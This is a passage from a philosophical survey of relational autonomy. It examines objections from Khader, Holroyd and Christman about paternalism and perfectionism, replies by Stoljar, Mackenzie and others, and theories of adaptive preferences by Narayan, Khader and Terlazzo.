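Khader objects to constitutively relational theories because people might use them to justify hard paternalism, which she worries often leaves oppressed people worse off in an unjust world. She does not think non-interference is valuable in itself and agrees that some liberals' devotion to it has protected men at women's expense. But restrictions on beauty practices, for example, might free some women from sexist expectations while depriving disabled women of a way to resist being seen as lacking in sexuality. The veiled women Narayan describes depend partly on income from a shrine, which people visit because of the women's visible purity. A reformer who closed the shrine for their benefit could leave them poor. The people affected are often the first to notice such effects, so a reformer who overrules them also loses information.

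Khader first objects that these theories make oppressed people more open to interference than the people who dominate them. If autonomy entitles people to run their own lives, and partly consists of good social conditions, then people in worse conditions have a weaker entitlement, however sensible they are. Defining autonomy this way also gives others a respectable reason to distrust oppressed people's opinions and testimony. Oshana replies that oppression reduces people's autonomy, and the theory only describes this. Khader answers that we have some choice about how to define moral concepts, and we should consider how people will use them.

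This charge is most serious if the right to decide varies with how autonomous a person is. As Christman argued, a bar on interference has to be all or nothing, so a relational theorist can set a threshold and protect everyone above it equally. The dominant would still be more autonomous than the oppressed, but both could have the same right to be left alone. The threshold helps only if most oppressed people are above it. On Oshana's theory, neither the woman living under the Taliban nor the monk is above it.

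The second charge is about coercion. The usual principled objection to coercing people for their own good is that it violates their autonomy, and relational theorists cannot raise it on behalf of people they consider non-autonomous. Also, if opportunities are part of autonomy, an official could claim to be increasing a woman's autonomy by forcing opportunities on her, for example by compelling her to leave a religious community so that she has more careers to choose from. As some evidence that people reason this way, Khader cites Narayan's observation that supporters of coercive policies against practices such as veiling often say that women with few options make choices that deserve less respect. She also quotes the editors of a collection on autonomy, who report that when women choose badly because of limited opportunities, "some infer their choices are not to be respected". This is evidence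 that people make the inference, but not that relational theories cause them to, and politicians who want to ban the veil have rarely needed a theory like Oshana's to do so.

Khader's third charge is that relational theories obscure what people lose when they are given opportunities they do not want. Her example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, who straightens her hair, keeps to a certain body shape and is careful to be agreeable. This makes white colleagues less likely to see her as hostile, and she may get better cases. Suppose Lydia has come to enjoy all this, and reformers remove the opportunity to do it. Other women may gain options in the long run, but Lydia loses something she cares about and may also lose part of her sense of who she is. The same behaviour used to serve her interests and live up to her moral ideals, and now she has to choose between them. If opportunities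 and self-government are parts of a single good, a reformer can tell Lydia that her new options make up for what she has lost, and even that she is now more autonomous.

A reformer could say this, but relational theorists do not have to agree. Sight and hearing are both parts of health, yet no doctor would tell a patient who has gone blind that her improved hearing makes up for it. A theorist can assess a person's opportunities and her self-government separately, as Mackenzie does. Khader accepts that this avoids equating the two, but says Mackenzie still has to explain how to weigh one against the other. If self-government always takes priority, it begins to look like the core of autonomy, and it is unclear why we should call opportunities part of autonomy at all. Khader thinks we can say that Lydia deserves better options without redefining autonomy to include them.

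### Replies to the objection

Oshana accepts that her theory permits some hard paternalism. Khader quotes her as saying that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed to preserve the autonomy" of a competent person whose own conduct threatens it. Her view is easiest to accept in extreme cases. Even Mill, a firm opponent of paternalism, thought the law should not let a man sell himself into slavery. But Oshana also thinks that a monk under obedience lacks autonomy, so preserving autonomy might mean keeping competent men out of monasteries. Holroyd rejects this kind of intervention. Overriding someone on a matter central to her identity is likely to harm her, and it shows little respect for careful choices. There are usually alternatives, such as arguing with her, discussing more egalitarian readings of her religion's texts, or setting up support for women who want to leave. Oshana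 also says that not everyone will have an autonomous life, in her sense, as a goal, and it is hard to see why the state should force one on people who don't.

Mackenzie, according to Khader, argues that a person's rationality protects her from coercive paternalism, whether or not she is autonomous. Most oppressed people are as rational as anybody else, so this would protect Lydia, the woman bound for the convent, and the Deferential Wife. Khader objects that philosophers usually say coercion is wrong because it stops people living autonomous lives. If Mackenzie thinks rationality matters because it allows people to govern themselves, she seems to be relying on the familiar concept of autonomy under another name. But she can reply more modestly that a rational person can understand what others propose to do to her and refuse for her own reasons, and that this may be enough to make her refusal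 count. Mackenzie and Holroyd would then protect roughly the same people and disagree about what to call the property that protects them.

Stoljar replies in her 2014 chapter that whether we may coerce someone depends on harm, not on whether that person is autonomous. Khader notes that Stoljar herself says liberals care about harm partly because they value autonomy. Stoljar also replies that coercion usually prevents people from pursuing other things autonomously. Khader answers that this is less true of oppressed people, since coercion might give them access to the activities that relational theorists value.

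Stoljar also replies that her theory supports giving women options but not forcing women to use them. A woman can be free to act against an oppressive norm and still follow it. Khader finds this restriction arbitrary. Theorists value these options for the kind of life they make possible, so she sees no clear reason why having the option should be enough. The usual answer is that we should respect a woman's autonomy, but Stoljar cannot give that answer for a woman who is not yet autonomous.

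Stoljar could give a simpler answer. If the police force a woman to remove her veil, she is no more able to do otherwise than if they force her to wear one. If autonomy is partly the freedom to act either way, compulsion reduces it in both cases. Khader would reply that this freedom requires only two options, whereas Stoljar wants women to be able to defy norms without serious loss. But Stoljar can reasonably want both. The answer shows that her theory gives nobody a reason to compel a woman simply to make her reject a norm.

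Khader's stronger rejoinder is that some options exist only if the state coerces people. Compulsory vaccination is the best way to give everyone the opportunity not to have rubella. Similarly, a woman may be unable to escape a beauty norm while everyone around her complies with it, and Clare Chambers has proposed banning breast implants for this reason. But much of this coercion is not paternalism. The state vaccinates a reluctant man largely to protect other people. If it stops one woman from having surgery so that others face less pressure, it should say so and defend the policy as fair to her. Stoljar therefore needs to explain when one woman must give up an option so that others can have one, and a theory of autonomy alone is unlikely to settle that question.

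Rosa Terlazzo (2015), in *Autonomy and Settling*, bases people's exemption from paternalism on well-being rather than autonomy. She appeals in particular to the value of settling, an idea she takes from the political theorist Robert Goodin. People settle on things such as a faith, a partner or a line of work, and organise their lives around them. An outsider who overrides such a commitment can do a lot of harm, even if he is right that another life would have been better. Terlazzo thinks this explains why adults are exempt and children, who have had less time to settle, are not. Her explanation would still hold if people turned out to be much less autonomous than they think.

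On this view, the Deferential Wife has strong protection whether or not her deference is autonomous, because she has built her whole life around it. Commitments can change, and Terlazzo observes that having once been a Catholic matters more to who someone is than having occasionally eaten kale. The weakness of her approach is that it protects people unevenly. Irina has just escaped a life she did not choose and may not yet have settled commitments, but she still has a strong claim not to be locked up for her own good. Terlazzo also says she is explaining why paternalism is wrong when it is, not arguing that it always is. Someone who could reliably improve a competent adult's life by overriding her choices would therefore do less wrong on Terlazzo's account than on Holroyd's.

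Daventry defends substantive theories by distinguishing a person's authority to govern herself from her success in doing so. Authority plausibly requires less. A new head teacher has the authority to run her school from her first day, even if she runs it badly or lets her deputy make every decision. Like Mackenzie in her review of Friedman, Daventry would therefore set a low, content-neutral threshold for authority and keep the more demanding theory for success. She cites Killmister's view that the capacity for autonomy, even if unexercised, is enough to make someone a political equal.

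Daventry also uses Stephen Darwall's distinction between two kinds of respect. We show recognition respect when we give a person proper weight in deciding what to do, and appraisal respect when we think well of her or of how she does something. A spectator can think a tennis player is terrible without thinking he may take her racket. Likewise, a theorist can doubt that the Deferential Wife governs herself well and still think that nobody may overrule her. This is the most direct answer to the five-step objection, because it denies that the first two premises are about the same kind of autonomy.

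Khader would reply that people confuse the two meanings. If an official reads in a report that a group of women "lack autonomy", he may well conclude that they cannot think for themselves. This is a good reason to write reports carefully, and perhaps to say "she has few options" when that is what we mean. But Khader's reply, like Friedman's argument from respect, is a prediction about how people will behave. If it came true, substantive theories would be dangerous to publicise, but they could still be correct about who governs herself.

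In *Defending Relational Autonomy*, Humphries (2025) defends constitutively relational theories more boldly. He accepts that they are perfectionist, though only "thinly". He also accepts that they imply many of us are less autonomous than we suppose, which he considers a problem with the world rather than the theory. He denies that they are paternalist, because they oppose the power relations that paternalism requires. In an earlier conference version, he connects this opposition to the republican ideal of non-domination, which holds that nobody should be subject to another person's unchecked power.

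This suggests an answer to Holroyd, who assumes that if the woman bound for the convent is not autonomous, her sister cannot have violated her autonomy. If autonomy partly consists in not being under other people's control, a sister who hides a passport takes away some of the autonomy the woman does have, just as a thief can wrong someone who owns very little. A relational theorist can object for that reason. But not every paternalist dominates. A court might restrict a woman's choices under a public law, hear her objections and allow an appeal, and its order might free her from a husband whose power had no such limits. She would be less dominated than before, though still restricted against her will. Humphries's defence therefore rules out much high-handed interference, but probably not all hard paternalism.

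### Which accounts remove the protection

Holroyd and Khader both criticize theories that make actual social conditions part of autonomy. Their criticism applies most clearly to Oshana's theory, but also to Stoljar's 2014 requirement that people be free to act against norms.

Stoljar's theory of 2000 concerns what a woman believes and whether she can see that it is false, so a change in the law would not make her autonomous unless it changed her mind. Khader's charge that the oppressed are less autonomous by definition fails against this theory, because powerful people accept false norms too, as the macho husband does. An official could not claim to give someone the ability to see that a norm is false just by removing an option, because a student whom the government bars from beauty salons may still believe that her worth depends on her looks.

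The five-step objection applies to this earlier theory, but only to individual choices. The student would lose protection for her beauty treatments but keep it for her degree. In one respect the theory is easier for paternalists to use than Oshana's, because it describes a defect in the woman's own understanding. Someone could present the salon ban as soft paternalism, although a warning would not correct the student's mistake, since she has probably heard many times that looks do not matter. Stoljar needs something like Daventry's distinction between authority and success to prevent this use of her theory.

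Holroyd's and Khader's arguments, as stated, do not apply to Benson's theory either, because it concerns a woman's attitude to herself and not her actual standing with others. But the physician's wife does not meet Benson's condition for autonomy, and if only autonomy protects people from having their choices overridden, her husband may decide whom she sees. She might even agree that he should. Benson can give a reason against this that Stoljar's 2000 theory does not supply. Each decision her husband makes for her will seem to confirm that she is unfit to make her own. This is a strong reason to give her choices back, beginning with small ones, though it would not rule out a single intervention in an emergency.

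The objection applies to procedural theories too, since their tests must also exclude some people, though procedural theorists often write as if it were only their opponents' problem. Christman's immigrant, whose upbringing kept her from considering any life except serving a husband, fails his first test. Because Christman uses autonomy to limit paternalism, the immigrant too seems to lose her protection from it. Khader acknowledges that on many procedural theories oppressed people are especially likely to fall short, since nobody encouraged them to develop the skills of reflection and imagination. She replies that this is a contingent fact about their upbringing and not part of the definition of autonomy. That difference is important in theory, but it would be little comfort to a woman who failed the test.

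The case of Beth, the philosopher whose dean had her brain secretly altered, shows that procedural theorists should also deny that a choice may be overridden simply because it is not autonomous. Her devotion to work is not her own on either Christman's account or Mele's, but the university's welfare officer may not lock her office at five o'clock to restore the rounded life she used to prefer. Reversing the operation by force for the sake of the old Beth would appeal to what she once wanted, not simply to her present lack of autonomy. Her colleagues should tell her what the dean did and offer to help her undo it. If she understands all this and says she would rather get on with her book, they have no more right to lock her out than to lock out Ann.

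## Christman's charge of perfectionism and Stoljar's reply

Christman (2004) objected in *Relational Autonomy, Liberal Individualism, and the Social Constitution of Selves* that theories which build social conditions into autonomy are perfectionist, and he developed the objection in his 2009 book. Perfectionism is the view that some ways of living are objectively good and, in its political form, that the state should promote them. Christman thinks perfectionism is indefensible and concludes that these theories must be wrong. He worries that a government could coerce someone like the Deferential Wife, and also that it could leave her alone but ignore her political views.

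Christman's targets are Oshana and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who defended both a theory of this kind and political perfectionism in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In *Relational Autonomy and Perfectionism*, Stoljar (2017) describes two of Raz's examples. A man trapped in a pit can choose when to sleep and when to move about, but nothing more important. A woman on a desert island has weightier choices, but a wild animal is hunting her, and she can think only about escaping it. Raz denies that either lives autonomously, because autonomy requires a varied range of worthwhile options. By the same standard, a woman who can become only a nun or a wife lacks autonomy, however well educated she is.

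Christman agrees that people need options for almost anything they might do. He objects to theorists deciding which options matter "independently of what the agent wants". Raz requires the options to include things that are objectively good. Oshana requires that nobody be able to interfere arbitrarily in a person's life, which seems to presuppose a fairly equal society. Stoljar gives the example of young African-American men whom the police may stop and search at will. Even on a day when nobody stops them, they lack the control over their lives that Oshana requires. Someone who believes in a strict social hierarchy will not share her standard, and Christman wants a theory of autonomy that such a person could accept.

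### Who gets a say

According to a review of Christman's *The Politics of Persons* (2009) in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he discusses autonomy mainly as a political status. Other citizens must count an autonomous person's commitments as reasons when they deal with her, and political power is legitimate only if autonomous people can speak for themselves. Losing this status is therefore serious even for someone nobody coerces.

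Suppose a mother tells a parliamentary committee taking evidence on religious schools that her faith teaches women to obey their husbands and that she wants her daughters to learn this. If the committee members think that no subservient woman is autonomous, they may treat her testimony as a symptom of what her community has done to her rather than as an argument. Christman has in mind people like her, who reason as well as anyone else and accept subservience out of sincere and reflective devotion. Daventry quotes him as calling the denial of such a person's autonomy "tantamount to silencing" her. Christman wants the struggle against oppression to leave "the most room for disparate voices", including those of people with authoritarian values.

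In a 2013 defence of substantive accounts, Suzy Killmister answers this worry by arguing that even an unexercised capacity for autonomy makes people political equals. On her view, the committee could believe that the mother does not govern herself and still owe her the same hearing as any other citizen. This works well for Oshana's theory, since a woman can be capable of running her own life even when her circumstances prevent it. It works less well for Stoljar's theory of 2000, on which women who have internalised a false norm cannot see that it is false. Stoljar would have to say that the mother is generally capable of governing herself and lacks only the ability to assess this one norm. That is plausible, but the committee is asking her about that very norm.

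### Three meanings of perfectionism

Stoljar replies that Christman's argument uses "perfectionism" in more than one sense. The word can mean that there are objective goods, which are good for people whether or not they want them. Ethical perfectionism adds that individuals should protect and promote good lives, and political perfectionism adds that the state should favour policies that do so. Someone might hold the first view without the other two. For example, they might think that playing music is objectively good, but deny that anyone has a duty to promote it or that the government should pay for lessons.

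Stoljar accepts, for the sake of argument, that Raz and Oshana are perfectionists in the first sense. She thinks this is a weak objection, because anyone who rejects moral relativism believes in objective goods. Christman presumably believes in at least one, since he thinks autonomy is valuable whether or not people desire it. But when he calls perfectionism indefensible, he means political perfectionism, and believing in objective goods does not commit anyone to that. Political liberals such as Christman rely on this distinction themselves when they hold that the state should remain neutral among all reasonable ideals, even if some ideals are sound.

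Stoljar also doubts that Oshana has to believe in objective goods. Oshana could simply be claiming that if we want people to be autonomous, we must also want some degree of equality, because people cannot control their lives while others dominate them. Similarly, a coach can say that a marathon requires months of training without thinking that anyone ought to run one.

Stoljar is right that the argument is invalid as it stands, but Christman could repair it by appealing to the role he gives autonomy. If the state gives people political standing only when they are autonomous, the values in its definition of autonomy will affect who has standing, even if the philosopher who wrote the definition thinks states should be neutral. A government that used Oshana's definition in this way would be acting on an egalitarian ideal that some of its citizens reject. But Oshana does not want governments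 to do this, since she separates personal autonomy from a citizen's political status. The repaired argument therefore shows that her concept is unsuitable for Christman's purpose, not that she is wrong about what it takes to control one's life.

### The committee and the court

Stoljar also argues that political perfectionism would be defensible even if these theories implied it. Following the philosopher Steven Wall, she says that if neutrality bars the state from enforcing any conception of justice that a reasonable citizen could reject, the state may be unable to enforce the best one. This problem is worse for Martha Nussbaum, who also defends neutrality, because she counts many views as reasonable, including astrology.

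Nussbaum thinks respect justifies accepting this drawback. She grants that we owe respect to people, not directly to their doctrines. But people's deepest commitments are part of their identity, so in her view a state that favours some reasonable commitments over others disrespects the people who hold the rest.

For Stoljar, respect depends on how the state reaches a decision, not on whose view prevails. Suppose a workplace committee is deciding whether to move to a new building. If the members who oppose the move can explain their reasons and respond to objections, the committee has respected them even if they lose the vote. Requiring the committee to remain neutral about the move would be absurd. A judge cannot decide a case and stay neutral between the two sides either, but she respects the loser by hearing his evidence and arguments in open court and giving reasons that respond to them.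 Stoljar takes this account of courts from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who says courts treat people as "capable of explaining themselves".

She also cites the legal scholar Denise Meyerson on psychological evidence that people care about more than winning. They want decision-makers to be polite, trustworthy and fair, and they see being allowed to give their side as a sign that they belong to the community. Stoljar admits that feeling respected is only fallible evidence of being respected, since a skilled swindler can also make people feel that way.

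Stoljar objects that Nussbaum's view would allow the state to disrespect some people. A white supremacist's racism may be as much a part of his identity as a nun's faith is of hers, and the state may certainly refuse to pass the laws he wants against interracial marriage. If hindering someone's deepest commitments is disrespectful, this refusal disrespects him, but Stoljar thinks the state owes him respect as a person whatever his views. Nussbaum, however, defends the freedom to pursue one's commitments only if one does not violate other people's rights, so she can deny that it is disrespectful to stop someone from violating them. We can therefore learn little from this example about people whose commitments mainly affect themselves.

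A better test is the court case Mackenzie (2019) describes in *Autonomía relacional, autoridad normativa y perfeccionismo*, a translation of a 2008 article. Ms B, who was forty-three, had run the social work department of a hospital before a malformation in her spinal cord left her paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator. She asked her doctors to switch it off. Psychiatrists found her competent to decide, changed their minds, and two months later found her competent again, but the hospital went on ventilating her. In 2002 the High Court ruled in her favour. The judge held that Ms B's right to decide about her own life and body outweighed the medical team's opinion of what was best for her.

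Suppose the judge had listened just as carefully, praised Ms B's evidence, and then ordered the ventilation to continue because life is an objective good. Ms B would have had a full hearing and a reasoned answer, but most people would say that the court had failed to respect her. A fair hearing is a good way to make decisions that people have to make together. The workplace committee had to choose one building for everybody, and a judge in a property dispute has to choose between two people who claim the same house. But nobody else had a comparable claim to decide whether Ms B should live on a ventilator, and a fair hearing could not have created one.

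Stoljar could say that a respectful procedure would have given Ms B the last word, because the life in question was hers. That seems right, but it limits the perfectionism that respect allows. On matters that belong to one competent person, the state could advise her and offer her alternatives but not impose its own idea of a good life. Stoljar's account is much more convincing for general policies. A government might pay for girls' science clubs but not for courses in wifely obedience. People who would have preferred the courses can argue against the policy and get an answer, and they remain free to live as they did before.

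### Is Christman's own theory neutral?

Christman claims that we do not need theories like Oshana's because his own account is morally neutral. Stoljar disputes its neutrality. Christman's condition against distorted reflection requires minimal education and exposure to alternatives, and Stoljar argues that most people have little chance of reflecting their way out of patriarchal norms unless schools give girls an equal education. Anyone who wants people to be autonomous in Christman's sense must therefore think that girls should have this opportunity, whether or not the girls or their parents want it. Christman objected to the same thing in Oshana's theory. If he dropped the requirement, he would have to count as autonomous the many people who feel no alienation because their view of themselves fits oppressive norms.

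A political difficulty also arises because some citizens reject equal schooling for girls. If their objection is reasonable, the state cannot insist on such schooling and remain neutral. But unless it insists, it cannot secure the conditions for autonomy, which is supposed to be a central liberal value.

Christman can answer part of this. On his account, schooling is a cause of autonomy but not part of its definition, as Stoljar acknowledges. A woman who never went to school but learned to think critically from her grandmother's books could pass his test, whereas on Oshana's account no amount of reading would make her example of a woman under the Taliban autonomous. Christman also requires only minimal education. A girl whose school is worse than her brother's might still learn to question what people tell her, so his test does not by itself require equality.

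He could also defend equal schooling as a matter of justice. Freyenhagen notes in *Autonomy’s Substance* that perfectionism normally means promoting the good, not securing justice. If the state owes girls an equal education because they are future citizens, it can provide one without holding that educated lives are better. But this defence helps Oshana just as much, because she can argue that the state owes everyone protection from domination, whatever kind of life they want to lead.

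Freyenhagen argues that every account of autonomy must rely on norms, including Christman's, which requires people to avoid manifest contradictions. A woman who really ought to look after her sick mother and really ought to join the resistance has commitments she cannot reconcile, but her reasoning may be perfectly good. Christman might say that consistency is a standard for thinking well, not for living well. Freyenhagen replies that reasonable people also disagree about standards for thinking, including what counts as evidence, and about how to distinguish them from standards for living.

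He suggests that liberals should ask whether reasonable people would accept an account's values after free and extended discussion, rather than whether the account is neutral. A substantive account might do better by this test than a procedural one. Nearly everybody in a society might agree that nobody can autonomously sell himself into slavery, while some religious communities reject a demand for reflection because they value openness to God over human decision. Stoljar reports a similar objection to Christman from Killmister, who thinks it is "highly contentious" to assume that citizens with different outlooks would all endorse even a content-neutral conception of autonomy. Christman has reason to take this test seriously, since he objects to substantive accounts for relying on values that citizens have not endorsed. But he would then have to show that more people can accept his values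 than Oshana's, and just calling his account procedural would not show that.

The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds a perfectionist element in Christman's hypothetical test, because it lets other citizens judge on behalf of a person who is supposed to speak for herself. The reviewer would require at least some actual reflection. That would make it harder for others to answer for her, but it would also deny political standing to people who have never examined their way of life, whom Christman wants to include.

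### Perfectionism without paternalism

Mackenzie accepts that her account is perfectionist but does not consider this a decisive objection. Like Benson, she holds that an autonomous person must regard herself as entitled to speak for herself, and she thinks people can sustain this attitude only in relationships of mutual recognition. She concludes that anyone committed to promoting autonomy should also want to protect the social conditions it depends on. She answers the charge of paternalism separately.

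The charges of perfectionism and paternalism are worth separating, because a policy can be open to one and not the other. The dispute about perfectionism concerns which values the state may act on and whose views count in choosing them. The dispute about paternalism, to which Holroyd and Khader contributed, concerns when anyone may override a person for her own good. The government that pays for science clubs acts on an idea of the good life but overrides nobody. The guard who pulls a traveller off the wrong train briefly overrides her, though he has no opinion about where she ought to go. The mother who testifies about religious schools wants the committee to treat what she says as an argument, and a promise not to interfere in her household would not achieve that. Ms B could already make herself heard as a citizen, and did so by suing the hospital, but she needed her doctors to stop treating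 her.

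## Judging a preference harmful without judging it non-autonomous

A friend of the Deferential Wife can think that deference is bad for her without deciding whether her preference for it is her own. Similarly, we can say that a man who takes up smoking at forty, knowing the risks, harms himself, and we don't need a theory of autonomy to say it. Several philosophers have tried to criticise preferences formed under oppression on similar grounds. They call a preference harmful, or the options that shaped it unjust, without telling the woman who holds it that it is not her own.

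### Narayan and the Pirzada women

In *Minds of Their Own*, Narayan (2002) objects to two pictures that Western feminists often have of women in other cultures. The "prisoner of patriarchy" follows her culture's practices only because somebody forces her to, and the "dupe of patriarchy" approves of them completely. Narayan compares both pictures with what she heard from the Pirzada women, who belong to a Sufi community in India, live in partial seclusion and veil in public.

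The women complained a great deal. In hot weather the burqa made them giddy and faint, and they could see so little that they tripped into drains. Some joked that it made them look like water buffaloes. Seclusion limited their schooling and movement, and they called themselves "frogs in a well" because they heard so little about what went on around them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seclusion also made them dependent on the men of the community.

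They also had reasons to keep the veil. It brought them standing and income from the shrine, they cared about their elders' approval, and many would have felt uncomfortable unveiled. The burqa was also practical, since a woman in a hurry could wear it over her old housework clothes. She could also tell her husband she was going to the bazaar, go to the cinema with a friend instead, and pass him in the street unrecognised.

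Narayan describes these women as "bargaining with patriarchy", a phrase made famous by Deniz Kandiyoti, rather than as its prisoners or dupes. In her view, each chooses a bundle of elements, only some of which she wants, because she lacks the power to take the bundle apart. A Pirzada woman might want the social standing that comes with veiling but not the heat. Sperry later described some of Luker's subjects in much the same way. Narayan also says that some women she knew in India gave in to pressure to accept an arranged marriage but understood quite clearly what they were agreeing to. People who live under obvious pressure may even be more realistic about their choices than people whose oppression is too subtle to notice.

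Narayan therefore counts a choice as autonomous as long as the person making it is an unimpaired adult whom nobody has literally coerced. A woman can meet this standard even if she is under great social pressure and has only one "morally palatable option". Narayan sets the standard this low because liberal feminists often respect a choice only if it is autonomous. If they also make autonomy hard to achieve, they have no grounds for defending the women who fall short.

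She thinks the state should protect women whom others force to comply, and improve women's access to education and employment. But she opposes coercion such as compulsory unveiling, which in her view takes away women's actual liberty in order to increase their potential autonomy. She asks readers to imagine the police chasing women who wear make-up, holding them and scrubbing their faces. A fair law of this kind would also be hard to write, because women who follow the same practice differ in how much pressure they are under and how much the practice means to them.

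Narayan's test gives nearly every adult the same protection, and nobody has to examine a woman's upbringing or values before respecting her decision. Narayan's value judgements are about the options a society gives women, not about whether a woman's choice is her own. The test is less convincing as a full account of self-government. Beth, the philosopher whose dean secretly had her values altered, passes it because she is a normal adult and nobody is now coercing her. It is also unclear what counts as literal coercion. If a woman's family would put her out on the street for going unveiled, the threat may leave her no more choice than a policeman would. But Narayan needs only a rule about when the state may use force, and her test can be right to rule out force against Beth even though it takes little account of her inner life.

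### Khader's appeal to flourishing

On Narayan's account, a woman who always gives the best food to her husband and sons may be choosing autonomously. It does not follow that her choice is good for her, and a development agency needs some way to discuss whether it is. Serene Khader's theory, which she published in 2011 and refined in 2012, is meant to provide one. She defines an adaptive preference by three conditions:

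1. The preference is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it under conditions that do not favour basic flourishing.
3. We have reason to believe that she would change it if she examined it and lived under better conditions.

The 2012 version describes the preference as "incompatible with an agent's basic welfare" and causally related to the oppression under which it formed. One sign of this relation is that the preference would disappear if the person lived in better conditions or knew more of the facts.

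None of these conditions mentions autonomy, so a preference can be adaptive and still be the person's own. The word "basic" also excludes many of the cases that troubled earlier writers. Nussbaum flourished without becoming an opera singer, and the fox can presumably eat other things. The student excels at college and has many friends, so her beauty treatments probably do not threaten her basic flourishing, however mistaken the norm behind them is. If a healthy, well-educated man joins an order that fasts severely, his preference may meet the first condition, but it does not meet the second.

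Khader calls her approach "deliberative perfectionism". It is perfectionist because it relies on an idea of what is good for people. According to the review of *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she wants public institutions to start from an intentionally vague idea of flourishing that needs little justification, then refine and apply it by deliberating with the women concerned.

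Suppose a health worker finds that the women in a village eat last and are badly nourished. She suspects something is wrong, relying only on the uncontroversial idea that people need enough food, and asks the women about it. One says that women need less food than men. Another knows that she needs more, but her husband would beat her if she took it. A third is fasting for a festival and will eat normally next week. The first woman might benefit from talking to a nurse, and the second needs protection or money of her own. The third needs no help, and the worker's suspicion was wrong in her case. The women would also help decide what counts as eating well in their village and what to change first. One might want a cooking stove first, because gathering firewood exhausts her more than hunger does.

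The second woman's case raises the question of whether forced trade-offs count as adaptive preferences. Khader thinks some do. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* disputes this and would reserve the term for psychological traits. It gives the example of a mother who cannot feed her daughter and realises that the girl will survive only if she marries a man with a steady income. The mother's idea of a good life may be sound, and she is choosing the better of two terrible options, much like the women Narayan describes. She needs food, and a discussion of her values would be insulting. It is more useful to ask, as BMJ's *Before we judge the preference* (2026) does, what would have to change for other options to become "livable".

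Vasanti's case is hard to classify for a different reason, since her resignation may not have been a preference at all. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's general approach but argues that development writers use "adaptive preference" for several states, and that a helper should respond to each differently. Someone resigned to violence may need only a safe place to go, whereas someone who thinks a wife deserves the violence might turn that place down.

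Khader does not say that a woman with an adaptive preference lacks autonomy, so she keeps whatever protection autonomy gives her, which is an advantage in practice. An official who thinks the Deferential Wife is non-autonomous can describe interference as soft paternalism, like knocking a glass of solvent from her hand. If he thinks only that her deference is bad for her, he has to admit that he wants to overrule a competent woman for her own good, which is hard paternalism and needs a much better defence.

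Khader also has practical reasons for caution, separate from her 2020 criticisms of other theories. She argues that people are less likely to take part in reforms that burden them heavily, and that a ban on beauty treatments could spread the idea that women are "stupid or preoccupied with trivialities". These reasons depend on a policy's effects, so they would not rule out a ban that worked well and placed little burden on people. Deliberation also doesn't settle what to do if the health worker and the women still disagree afterwards. Giving the women the final say would protect them from being overruled, but if the worker has it, they are protected only if she accepts that she may not overrule a competent adult.

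### Does autonomy return through the third condition?

Khader openly moves the value judgement from autonomy to welfare, but the third condition complicates this. If two women eat too little, and only one would eat more in a prosperous village, both are still equally hungry now. If welfare were all that mattered, their preferences would be equally worrying. A natural reason for treating them differently is that the preference that would persist is more truly the woman's own, but that is a judgement about autonomy.

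Khader can explain the third condition in another way. In her later overview, *Adaptive Preferences*, she says that an acceptable theory should assume people generally desire their own flourishing. If so, what they want under good conditions is evidence of what is good for them. When many people with good alternatives still want something that looks harmful, we may have misunderstood either the practice or what people need. The third condition would then check the onlooker's idea of welfare rather than serve as a hidden test of autonomy. This explanation works better for practices that many people keep than for one woman who goes on starving herself despite having plenty, because her persistence is weak evidence that starvation is good for her.

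*Beyond Adaptive Preferences* (2021) challenges the assumption that people always move towards flourishing and away from subordination once nothing is imposed on them. It argues that this assumption is false and cannot explain all the ways in which women become complicit in their own subordination. The Deferential Wife might be an example, since she already knows the feminist arguments and remains proud of her role. If she would still defer after years with money of her own and plenty of friends, her deference does not meet Khader's third condition, so it is not an adaptive preference even if it is bad for her. Khader could accept this, because her concept is meant to identify preferences that reformers have some hope of changing with the person's agreement.

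Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in her life and bad from another, because some experiences transform what she cares about. The wife may be better off with her deference at forty, when her friendships, home and pride all depend on it, but regret every year of it at sixty, after a divorce and a career. A reformer who appeals to her welfare would need to say whether he is trying to benefit her as she is at forty or as she might be at sixty, and neither choice is obviously wrong.

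### Terlazzo's test of the alternatives

Terlazzo thinks Khader's perfectionism spoils an otherwise excellent theory. In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (2014), she distinguishes two kinds of respect we owe everyone. Primary recognition respect means letting people live by their own convictions, and secondary recognition respect means also being prepared to recognise those convictions as valuable. A government with an official list of human goods can show primary respect by offering the goods without forcing anyone to take them. But it fails to show secondary respect to a citizen whose idea of a good life conflicts with the list, because it has already decided that her preferences are defective. Terlazzo thinks this criticism applies to Khader as well as to Nussbaum.

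In 2016 Terlazzo proposed an account of adaptive preferences that was meant to show both kinds of respect. On this account, a person's preference is sufficiently autonomous if she has kept it after reflecting on it in the light of other options that are genuinely valuable, that she recognises, and that are live for her (she can seriously imagine taking them). If she has had no such options, the preference is adaptive. Terlazzo calls the account "indirectly substantive" because it requires a judgement about the value of the alternatives but doesn't limit what the person may finally prefer.

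Nussbaum met women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or bus services and did not think this was bad, because they had never known anything else. On Terlazzo's test, their contentment is adaptive. If a school and a bus service arrived, and some of the women considered using them but decided to go on as before, their preference would be autonomous, although its content had not changed. An official would need to say only that the women had not yet had a fair chance to choose, which most people would find less insulting than being told that a life without buses is worthless.

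Khader and Terlazzo disagree about women who have had no alternatives but would not have wanted them. Suppose a Pirzada woman has never had a real opportunity to live unveiled, and would keep the veil if she had one. Her preference is not adaptive on Khader's definition, because better conditions would not change it, but it is adaptive on Terlazzo's, because she has not kept it when she had a real alternative. An advantage of Terlazzo's test is that an observer can check what options a woman had, and need not guess what she would do under better conditions. But the test also counts more women's preferences as adaptive, including some that a new option would not change.

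On Terlazzo's account, an adaptive preference is one that is not autonomous enough, so calling a preference adaptive still means judging it non-autonomous. She avoids only the claim that certain ways of life can never be autonomous. Holroyd's worry about the woman bound for the convent therefore still applies. If her country bars women from almost every other occupation, she may fail Terlazzo's test however well she reasons, and her sister could argue that hiding the passport overrides nothing that deserves respect. Terlazzo can answer with her separate argument that people have a strong interest in the commitments they have settled on, whether or not those commitments are autonomous. A government could then use her theory of adaptive preferences to decide where to provide more options and her theory of settling to decide whom to leave alone.

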